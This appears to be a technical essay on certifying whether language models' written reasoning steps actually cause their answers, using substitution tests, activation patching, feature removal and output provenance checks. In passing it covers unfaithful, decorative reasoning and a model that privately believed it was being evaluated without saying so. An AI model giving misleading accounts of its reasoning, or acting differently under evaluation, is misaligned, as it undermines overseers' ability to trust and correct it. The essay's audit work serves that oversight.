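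Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to this ideal. It produced no false alarms in 1,084 matched certificates. Of its 50 misses, 49 were premises like P1 and one was a negative rule, "Flolpuses are not flulpuses". But its rate of "wrong reasoning" is 98%, higher than GPT-4o's, because it lays out its steps so uniformly that the blind spot appears in almost every problem.

Rules such as P2 and P3 give a fairer test, because a step that uses one should repeat the new word. For these rules, the audit detected every dependence in GPT-4o's traces. As far as this test shows, GPT-4o followed the rules in every problem. We can't tell from the 66% whether it used the premises that introduce the characters.

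Local substitution might settle that, but it works only some of the time. It showed that GPT-4o's step about Stella the bonkus depended on the premise that introduces her. Another problem has a similar step, which says that Rex is a bunpus and therefore a belnus. The program couldn't parse the output after local substitution in that case, so the question remains open.

Both steps also appear among 30 cases that Nakamura labels misrepresentation, in which a step cites a premise but doesn't change under consistent substitution. For Stella, the label is wrong as a claim about what the model did. Her certificate is still accurate because its verdict field names the kind of substitution. Without that detail, a summary would be a false accusation of misrepresentation.

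### The evidence pack and its corrections

Nakamura published the evidence as a fixed release of 4,539 files. Each model has 50 folders, one per problem, which hold the original output, the exact text of every altered prompt, the output for each probe and the certificates. The release also contains the baseline runs and the source code with its tests.

The design separates the work into two phases. In the first, the program calls the model, and a repeat could give different text. In the second, it computes verdicts from the stored text, and a repeat always gives the same result. A verifier needs to rerun only the second phase, which takes one common software library. There are three checks:

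- A comparison of checksums shows whether any file has changed since the release.
- A validator tests whether the files have the right format and refer to files that exist, whether the prompts contain the intended substitutions, whether the steps match the proof and whether the certificates are consistent with the rest.
- Another program recomputes every table of results from the certificates.

The checksums don't show which model produced the outputs, and they can't reveal a mistake that was in the files from the start, such as the two that Nakamura found in the first version of the audit.

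One mistake was in the program that makes substitutions. It worked through the premises one by one and sometimes renamed a word that it had already renamed, so one premise might mention a "zqzqzqfumpus" and another a "zqfumpus". This broke the chain that consistent substitution is supposed to preserve. The other mistake was in the scoring, which paired the model's steps with the proof's steps in order. If a model began by restating a premise, every later pair was wrong. The corrected program pairs steps by their conclusions.

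After the corrections and the new runs, the results for GPT-4o changed as follows:

| Result | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 1,107 | 1,127 |
| F1, all dependences | 0.783 | 0.806 |
| F1, only rules that supply a step's predicate | 0.835 | 0.885 |
| Recall for those rules | 97.4% | 100% |
| F1 of the rerun baseline | 0.346 | 0.343 |
| Problems with an unresponsive step | 14 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
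| Of these, problems where the step ignored such a rule | 2 | 0 |
| Steps that cite a premise but don't respond to it | 12 | 30 |

After the correction, the headline rate more than doubled, but the only two cases that suggested a real fault in GPT-4o's reasoning disappeared. The model therefore looked better, although the headline rate alone would make it look worse.

Two other findings also disappeared. The first version reported that the audit became less accurate as the chain grew longer. In the corrected version, F1 was 0.807 for three steps, 0.820 for four and 0.794 for five, which shows no trend. The first version also reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had an unusual habit of commenting on the puzzle instead of solving it. Its F1 was 0.161, or 0.320 after an adjustment to the parser. But some of its prompts were the ones with mismatched words, and the audit had scored the model's replies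 as failures when it correctly pointed out that the chain was broken.

A verifier who had only the outputs could easily have believed in that habit, but the prompts make the cause obvious. An audit certificate should therefore always store the full altered prompt, not just a description of the change. It should also include the correction history, so that a verifier can see which conclusions held up when the test was repeated. In this case, the F1 scores held up much better than the findings about particular models.

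### How many repeats are enough

GPT-4o's 39 false alarms amount to an error rate of about 5% among the pairs where the proof has no dependence. That sounds low, but an audit makes many comparisons. A problem with four steps and six premises has 24 pairs, close to the average in Nakamura's audit. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false flag, we should expect 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false flags, and there is a 71% chance of at least one. (This treats all 24 pairs as having no dependence, so it is slightly too high.)

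Nakamura suggests taking the majority of three comparisons. If the errors are independent, a false flag then needs at least two errors out of three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073.

The rate of false flags falls from 5% to about 0.7%, the expected number from 1.2 to about 0.17, and the chance of at least one to 16%. Each of the three comparisons needs its own fresh run of the original prompt. If all three use the same original run and its wording was a fluke, they will all be wrong.

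Independence is a strong assumption here. Even at temperature 0, repeating the same prompt can produce different outputs. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's repeated runs gave distinct text, compared with 9% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches, and that the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the results. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 users can't choose a temperature, and runs each task three times to see how much the results vary.

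The variation between identical runs is concentrated where no option is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probability of a possible next word shifts negligibly between runs when it is near 0 or 1, but significantly when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, similarly says that the variation remaining at temperature 0 is limited to a few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability.

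Voting helps less when errors are concentrated in a few comparisons. Suppose that 90% of comparisons never go wrong and the other 10% go wrong half the time, for an average error rate of 5%. A majority of three votes on one of the unreliable comparisons is still wrong half the time, so voting leaves the rate at 5% and the expected number of false flags at 1.2. If instead 20% of comparisons go wrong a quarter of the time, voting reduces the rate from 5% to only 3.1%. An auditor therefore can't quote the 0.7% figure without evidence that errors are independent. The certificate should list every vote for every pair so that a verifier can see which pairs were unstable.

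*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need an assumed error rate. The auditor runs the original and altered prompts k times each and measures the difference between the two groups of outputs. The auditor then pools the outputs, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the difference again, repeating this many times. If the change had no effect, the original difference should be similar to those from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a difference at least as large as the original one.

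For a certificate with standard forms, a verifier can calculate the p-value by hand in the clearest case, where S1 reads, say, "tumpus" in all k original runs and "zqtumpus" in all k altered runs. Only two groupings of the runs separate the words completely, the real one and the one with the two groups swapped. With three runs each, there are 20 possible groupings, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 10%. With seven runs each, there are 3,432, and the p-value can be as low as 0.06%.

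An auditor who tests 24 pairs also has to correct for the number of tests, most simply by dividing the usual 5% threshold by 24, which gives 0.21%. Six runs each give 0.22%, just above that threshold, so the auditor needs seven. Three runs are enough to settle a vote but too few to show an effect by this standard.

### When an edit changes more than the premise

A low p-value shows that the two prompts produced different outputs, but the difference may come from the edit's wording rather than its meaning. This is the main difficulty in ordinary prose, but it is a small risk in an artificial puzzle because "tumpus" and "zqtumpus" are equally meaningless.

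*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and merely paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The first rate alone therefore doesn't show an auditor that the model relied on gender. Every edit in natural language combines the intended change with new words, and the model may react to either.

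Their remedy is the rephrasing control, but with a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the edit under test, because larger edits change the answer more often. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the answer changed 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. If an auditor replaces one word in P2, the control should also replace one word, such as "every" with "each".

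Repeated sampling can't substitute for this paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues tested four edits, such as removing gender or adding expressions of uncertainty, on three triage questions and two Llama models. The effect was larger than the variation between identical runs in 14 of the 24 combinations, but in 12 of those 14 it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The method can still detect an effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time.

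The control is imperfect because a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a medical case. Real effects must then be larger to be detected, and the test may miss some. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a negative result as "no different from paraphrasing", not as proof that the premise had no effect. Their tests also average over many patients, so a certificate about one patient would need many paraphrases of that patient's case.

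Language models usually write these edits, which adds another source of error. *RATE* (2024), a method for finding what influences the models that score text during training, checks for such errors by asking for a second rewrite that undoes the first. If the first rewrite changed only its target, the scores should return to their original distribution. They didn't, so the rewrites had changed other things too. An auditor can run the same check on a premise by changing the patient's age, changing it back with the same tool, and seeing whether the original answer returns.

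### Premise tests on medical questions

Removing a fact avoids having to choose a replacement, but it doesn't avoid these problems. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the facts in 30 medical exam questions and write versions of each question with one fact missing. They ran each version 50 times and compared how much removing a fact changed the answers with how often the explanations cited that fact.

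One question concerns a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses food. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned that she was alert and oriented on arrival, although removing that fact had the largest effect of any, 0.32 on the study's scale. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were only 0.07 and 0.10. Across all the questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often the explanations mentioned it was 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

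Matton and colleagues kept the number of runs to 50 by using a statistical model that assumes similar facts have effects of similar size across the data set. That assumption is reasonable for research but awkward for a certificate, because the estimate for one patient then depends partly on other patients. A verifier would have to accept the assumption or do more runs. The method also has trouble with correlated facts. If a low weight and a refusal to eat both suggest the same illness, removing either one may not change the answer, just as P2 seems not to matter when P5 provides another route to the conclusion.

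Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on six models and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Models that were more consistent in giving the same answer responded less to removals, and the researchers warn that a consistent model may just have a stable shortcut.

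Chance could explain part of this pattern. A model with low confidence in its answer often changes it between runs, even when nothing has been removed from the question. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent of the six, gave its most common answer in 73% of repeated runs at temperature 0.7, so two runs on the same unaltered question would disagree at least 27% of the time. Its answers changed after 28% of removals. If those tests used the same temperature, the removals may have had no effect. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, chance accounts for at most about half of the 33% rate of change, so some of that sensitivity is probably real. Rerunning the unaltered question as a control would show how much of the change is due to chance.

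In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome and cited both the syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as concepts behind its answer. The test classified both as causal. But the printed case describes only the child's physical signs and the mother's history and mentions neither condition, so it is unclear what the test removed. A verifier would need the altered prompts here too.

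Medical premises also differ from P2 in that a new fact often shouldn't change the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed ages, negated findings and reversed words like "mild" and "severe" in questions for 14 models. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions, and in none did both think the correct answer had clearly changed. A careful reasoner would then give the same answer as before, so an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether the model read the new fact.

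Xu and colleagues therefore also looked for the new fact in the trace. In one question, they replaced acute mountain sickness with chronic. Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and answered with the same drug as before. In the 11 models whose traces they could examine, 72.9% of such edits had no effect on the trace or the answer. This count relies on a search for particular words, and a model might take a fact into account without repeating it. But when a language model judged the traces by meaning, the figure was 74.3%. If the new fact is missing from the trace and the answer is unchanged, that is better evidence that a model missed the premise than an unchanged answer alone. The models are small or old, so the rate may be quite different for current ones.

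Other studies delete steps from the trace and leave the question unchanged. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that, across 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Afolabi and colleagues found that about 10% of steps mattered individually and that deletions improved answers about as often as they harmed them. Low rates like these are ambiguous because a model can restore the missing step as it continues. For this reason, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead of its text in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*.

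For a medical certificate, the auditor should choose edits whose correct effect is known before the model runs. Clinicians may disagree about the effects of many edits. The two clinicians in the study by Xu and colleagues agreed only weakly when they could label an altered question as clear, ambiguous or changed. Edits to calculations are easier to check. If a drug's dose is 5 mg per kilogram and the auditor changes the patient's weight from 80 kg to 60 kg, the recommended dose should fall from 400 mg to 300 mg, and a checker can test that without asking a doctor.

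## Measurements taken inside the model

Rerunning a model with a changed premise shows whether the premise affects its answer, but not how. An auditor with access to the model's internal values can test a reasoning step more directly by changing what the model computed at that step and leaving the text unchanged.

### How activation patching works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and another (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list, which then passes to the next layer. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations.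 After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to produce the next token.

When the model writes S2, it draws on the activations at the words of S1 and on those at P2 and everywhere else in the prompt. Activation patching replaces the activations at one place with those from another run to see whether the rest of the output changes.

The Alex puzzle needs a small addition first, because it has no definite answer once P2 reads "every wumpus is a glumpus". Suppose the auditor adds P6, "Every glumpus is a rompus", and asks whether Alex is a dumpus or a rompus. The test then has four steps:

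1. Clean run: the model gets the original P2, writes "Alex is a tumpus" and answers "dumpus".
2. Donor run: the model gets the altered P2, writes "Alex is a glumpus" and answers "rompus". The auditor saves the activations at "glumpus" from one layer.
3. Patched run: the model gets the original prompt again, with S1 as it first wrote it. At the chosen layer, the auditor overwrites the activations at "tumpus" with the saved ones.
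4. The model writes the rest. If it now answers "rompus", the content of S1 reached the answer.

The auditor has to predict the new answer in advance, because overwriting activations can also damage the computation and change the answer arbitrarily. This intervention is an internal version of the mediation test. The prompt and the written step stay the same, and only the model's representation of the step changes.

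### Results for two small models

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. Their puzzles contain facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about invented names, some of them irrelevant. To answer, the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts and write each intermediate name on a numbered line. They used 50 puzzles for each chain length. For every step in each puzzle, they made a version with one fact changed, and they used a program to confirm that all 1,000 altered versions had a derivable answer. They tested only runs that gave the correct answer in the exact format required, which left 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller.

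The main results for Qwen3-4B come from layer 8 of 36:

| Intervention | Purpose | Moved to the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the step | Main test | 76.9% |
| Put the same activations at a random place | Does the position matter? | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and rewrite the whole trace | Estimate the highest achievable rate | 83% |
| Patch after the answer | Check for errors in the procedure | 0% |
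| Edit the name in the text | Compare with the usual test | 88.2% |

The random placement probably has some effect because the copied activations carry the alternative name wherever they are placed. About 66 of the 76.9 percentage points therefore depend on patching the right position. In another control, the researchers patched in a name from an unrelated puzzle, and the model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases.

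Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report the main result as about 96% of the achievable effect, although the two rates in the table give 93%. By either figure, the content of most steps that Qwen3-4B wrote affected the answer.

The result depends on which layer is patched. The rate was 78.3% at layer 4, but the effect had disappeared by layer 20, presumably because later tokens had already incorporated the relevant information from the step. An auditor who patched only layer 25 would find no effect and might wrongly report that the steps were decorative.

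### Why text editing gives higher scores

For the comparison in the last row, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the name in the written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Among matched cases, 111 moved to the predicted answer only after a text edit and 14 only after a patch, a net difference of 11.4 points. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two-step puzzles compared with 6.6 for six-step ones.

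One likely reason is that a text edit is visible to the model. The edit leaves a transcript that contradicts the prompt, and the model may reread the new line and use it even if it would not have used that line in an ordinary run. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore advise treating scores from text editing as upper bounds.

That seems a sensible reading for these puzzles, but patching can also miss real dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still read it. Even the patch to the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time, so some of the gap probably comes from failed patches. Text editing can also give too low a score when a model corrects the error. A certificate should report both rates where possible.

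Qwen3-1.7B did worse. Patching moved its answer as predicted in 54.8% of cases at its best middle layer, compared with 67.6% for text editing. Its patching rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. The smaller model's text-editing rate stayed 9 to 19 points above its patching rate, so someone who relied on text edits would have missed much of the problem.

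Two models from one family are too few to show that written steps matter more as models grow. Larger models may be able to do such lookups without writing anything down. The puzzles are also unusually easy to audit, because each step is a single name, the prompt dictates the layout, and the auditor knows which tokens to patch and what answer to expect. In a medical opinion, one fact may be spread over several sentences, and nobody can specify in advance exactly what opinion a patch should produce.

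### Task difficulty and signals that only predict

The fall in Qwen3-1.7B's rate seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that errors planted in the text have more effect on harder tasks. In their matched comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the model followed an altered number in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. When they inserted a false statement in words, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 12.4% on school arithmetic and 65.5% on hard reasoning tasks. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was less affected, at 5.1% and 16.8%.

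Part of the conflict comes from how each study measured whether the model had followed the error. Jia and Mu generally counted any wrong final answer, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only one predicted answer. A model that fails a hard problem for another reason raises the first rate but not the second, so a predicted answer is better evidence that the model followed the error. Scoring errors also inflated the first rate. On a random sample of the hard reasoning tasks, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. Jia and Mu trace such disagreements to faulty scoring of answers that are words or option letters. Even the annotators' rate was higher than the rate on the easier tasks.

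Jia and Mu also trained small classifiers on Gemma's activations to predict whether the model would ignore an altered step. The best was right 79.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. They then tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its activations in the direction that a classifier had found. This had no detectable effect in 11,556 runs. Pushing in eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

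An auditor may be able to use a model's activations to predict its behavior but not to control it. A certificate that reports only a classifier's reading therefore doesn't show that anything depended on the premise.

### Removing internal features

A single activation usually mixes several concepts. Researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of features. Only a few features are active at once. An automated method then labels each feature, for example "cultural heritage", based on the texts that activate it.

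In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such features to compare a model's direct answer with the answer it gives after reasoning. The test covers five models and four sets of questions, and only cases where the two answers agree. At the point of the answer, the researchers find the features that are active in both runs, subtract them from the direct run and measure the fall in the answer's probability:

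Δp = P(answer, all features present) − P(answer, shared features removed).

Removing the shared features had nearly as much effect as removing the same number of the most strongly active features. Removing the same number of other features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. For Qwen3-8B on one set of logic questions, removing the shared features had 96% of the effect of removing every active feature.

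Counting shared features would be a poor substitute for this test. When a measure of overlap was above its median, Δp was above its own median only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Δp usually peaked in the middle or later layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the peak or the average over layers, so a certificate has to specify which one was used.

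The test is less useful for a reasoning audit than its controls suggest. Suppose a model guesses "dumpus" from the word's place in the puzzle and writes S1 and S2 without using them. The features behind that shortcut could be active in both runs, and removing them would lower the answer's probability. Δp would then be high even though the steps didn't affect the answer. A high Δp shows only that the two answers depend on shared features. Patching a step tests whether that step contributed.

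Feature labels bring a further risk because the autoencoder only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for that sense of "culture", but after a small change of wording, the main features are about workplace culture. They also compared the 20 strongest features before and after paraphrasing, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. Averaged over layers, the overlap after a single synonym swap was 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.37 for GPT-2, so GPT-2 kept roughly 11 of the 20. After another model rephrased the sentence, the overlap was 0.54 for Gemma and 0.13 for GPT-2.

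Some of this instability comes from the models, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff also retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder and reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. An auditor who removes features should therefore repeat the test on paraphrases and identify the features by number, since the labels may be misleading.

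### What a formal bound would add

These measurements cover only the tested runs. A proof based on how the model works could cover every input in a stated range. It might then support even exclusivity, which otherwise requires checking each variation separately.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could work on a toy task. Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny one-layer models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models learned to attend much more strongly to larger numbers and to copy the number they attended to. Gross and colleagues wrote programs that use this knowledge to compute a score from a model's weights, and proved that the score cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. The proof and a record of the computation together form the witness.

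| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third shows the main difficulty, which is that the proof must assume the worst about any part of the model the researchers can't explain. These worst cases compound from one part to the next until the guarantee becomes useless, even if the actual errors are small.

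Gross and colleagues also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) in principle avoids this with a general recipe for turning a dictionary of features spanning several layers into a proof. But on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives useful bounds only for single MLP layers, not for the whole model.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got further at the scale of GPT-2 by changing the model. The task was to choose the right closing quotation mark. Somani removed one kind of operation from the network, replaced an attention component with a short program and isolated a circuit with three connections. A solver then proved that, on all 1,280 fixed prompts, the circuit follows the intended rule and ignores irrelevant changes. It also proved that each connection matters for some of the prompts. The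 check took 67 seconds.

The second property is a form of exclusivity for a finite list of prompts. The proof applies to the rebuilt model, and Somani makes no such claim about the original. The method was also sensitive to small differences between tasks. On an equivalent task with brackets, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. In an earlier experiment on a tiny model, retraining restored the right answers, but the model produced them by bypassing the installed program. Checking only the outputs would not have revealed this.

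Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a more modest approach in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from an observation about attention on one input and certify that it holds for a bounded set of small disturbances to that input. The hard part for a reasoning audit would be showing that this set includes the changes of wording that matter.

### What Anthropic expects from such tools

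Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into components, but this has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a shift towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

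One of Lindsey's reasons is that models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down, which matches OpenAI's finding about Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The team finds tools that translate activations into text more promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), describes one kind. One language model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation matches the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

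Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also unsuitable as a witness, because a language model writes the descriptions and training rewards a good reconstruction without directly rewarding a true explanation. An auditor could still use a description to decide where to patch.

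### Fields for internal evidence

A certificate for an internal measurement needs a standard format, and *BlockCert*, by Andric (2025), offers a starting point. It certifies that a replacement for one layer of a model behaves like the original on a given set of prompts. The certificate file lists the model, layer, prompts, pass marks, results and hashes of the stored data. A short program checks the hashes, recomputes the results and confirms that they justify the verdict.

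The certificate format is more useful than the certified result. In Andric's experiments, the replacement layers were copies of the originals with the same weights, so close agreement shows that the software works but explains nothing about the model. One GPT-2 certificate covers only two prompts. Andric also distinguishes these certificates from formal proofs, because they summarise repeatable measurements and do not guarantee anything about other inputs.

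For activation patching, the certificate should record:

- Weights: a hash of the files and the numerical precision, since a model's name can cover several versions.
- Runs: the full prompts and outputs of the clean, donor and patched runs, with the predicted answer that the auditor fixed beforehand.
- Layer: the exact point in the network, and either the results for every layer or the rule for choosing one.
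- Token positions: the tokenizer version, the first and last token of each patched span, and the rule for spans of different lengths. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane lined up the ends and cut off the excess.
- Donor activations: the saved values or a hash of them.
- Controls: the results for a random position, the fact in the prompt, a patch after the answer and an unrelated donor, with the random seed.
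- Outcomes: for each run, whether the answer moved as predicted, changed in another way or stayed the same.
- Code: the patching program, its software libraries, the settings for generating text and the numerical tolerance for a repeat.

If the auditor removed features, the certificate also needs a hash of the autoencoder and the list of feature numbers.

A verifier with the weights can repeat the whole test from these fields. Without the weights, the verifier can confirm only that the recorded outcomes produce the reported rate.

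## Evidence that the recorded answers came from the named model

A verifier who can't run the model has to rely on recorded outputs. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the named model wrote the text. If an auditor changed "tumpus" to "glumpus" in a recorded answer before hashing the file, every later hash comparison would still succeed.

Recording more of the run does not by itself prove which model produced the answers. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) have a server commit to the model's activations as well as its answer, which adds about 1% to the running time of a LLaMA2 model. But a server can commit to another model's activations just as easily, and the researchers point out that checking the commitments alone does not establish provenance.

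Even if the auditor is honest, the host, meaning the company whose computers run the model, may have run something other than the named model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a host could save money without the customer noticing, such as using a smaller model at busy times, compressing the weights, skipping layers or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Accidental faults can have the same effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped models from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers.

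### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

One check is to run the same prompt through the named model again and compare the answers, but they can differ even if the recorded answer came from that model. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because 100.4 rounds down both times, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

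A model adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation, and the GPU splits this work among many small processors. The order in which the GPU combines their results depends on its type, the software and the number of requests in the batch. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, and other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which parts.

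The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model picks. That choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The model always took the token with the highest score, yet produced 80 different outputs.

### Signed receipts and exact reruns

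The weakest remedy is a signed receipt. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe the receipts that their own commercial platform issues. Each contains a model identifier, the GPU type, and hashes of the request and output, and the host signs it with a private key. A verifier with the matching public key can confirm that the host vouched for this answer to this prompt.

Song dismisses receipts because the host signs them, and the customer wants to detect cheating by the host. This objection is good when only the host is under suspicion, but in an audit the auditor might cheat too. If OpenAI signed each output as it left the server, an auditor could not change "tumpus" to "glumpus" without OpenAI's help. The verifier would still have to trust OpenAI about which model wrote the text.

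A rerun can expose a dishonest host if nothing else varies between runs, so EigenAI fixes everything else that could affect the result. Each request specifies the software package, the GPU type, the driver version, the rule for choosing tokens and the seed, a number that determines all the random choices. Modified GPU software adds numbers in the same order every time. An honest rerun therefore produces the same bytes, and a single different character shows that the record is false.

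Rerunning a request to check an answer requires the model's weights and the right kind of GPU, so an outsider can't do it for a closed model like GPT-4o. On EigenAI, anyone can dispute an answer within a set period. A committee of other participants then reruns the request, and the host loses a deposit if too few of them get the same output. A verifier who relies on this committee has to trust that honest participants hold at least two thirds of the money at stake.

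### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

Most hosts don't fix their hardware and software this strictly, so Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that allows for rounding. It relies on a common way of choosing tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the seed can reproduce the random numbers, so only rounding should make its totals differ from the host's.

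The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, it measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. Suppose the recorded token is "Thus", with a total of 14.01, and the highest total is 14.02, for "So". Rounding could cause that gap of 0.01. But if the recorded token is "glumpus", with 6.1, and "tumpus" has 19.3, the gap of 13.2 is too large to come from rounding. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the model can process all the positions at once.

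In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly separated models with weights compressed to 4 bits from uncompressed ones. It was less sensitive to small changes in settings when the host and the verifier used different GPUs. Generating text at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Redwood Research could have checked its DeepSeek-R1 hosts this way, since anyone can download that model's weights.

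An audit would need to change how the test combines its results. Karvonen and colleagues cap large gaps and average over many tokens, which works well for detecting a fault that affects the whole text. A forger who changes one word in a long trace would barely move the average. The certificate should therefore list the largest gaps as well as the average.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's activations, which the host compresses and sends with the answer. These detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but they can't show that the model generated the text. An auditor could write "Alex is a glumpus" by hand, run the named model on it and record genuine activations that match the text, even though the model didn't write it.

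To check either kind of fingerprint, a verifier needs the model's weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer. An outside verifier can therefore use them with open models but not closed ones.

### Attestation by secure hardware

For a closed model, the verifier could trust a chip instead. Some processors and GPUs can run software in a protected area that the host's own staff can't normally read or alter. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one, without seeing the weights.

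The verifier must rely on the manufacturer to protect its keys, write sound firmware and prevent attacks that extract secrets from timing or power use. Song adds that these attestations work only on particular GPUs and don't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Song also cites measurements by Cai and colleagues in which an H100 GPU lost 2.9% of its throughput with 64 requests at once and 15.4% with one at a time. These losses are small enough that attestation looks like the most practical option for a closed model today, if its developer cooperates.

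### Cryptographic proofs of a run

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip manufacturer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim of having a provider commit to a model once, then prove that this model produced each response.

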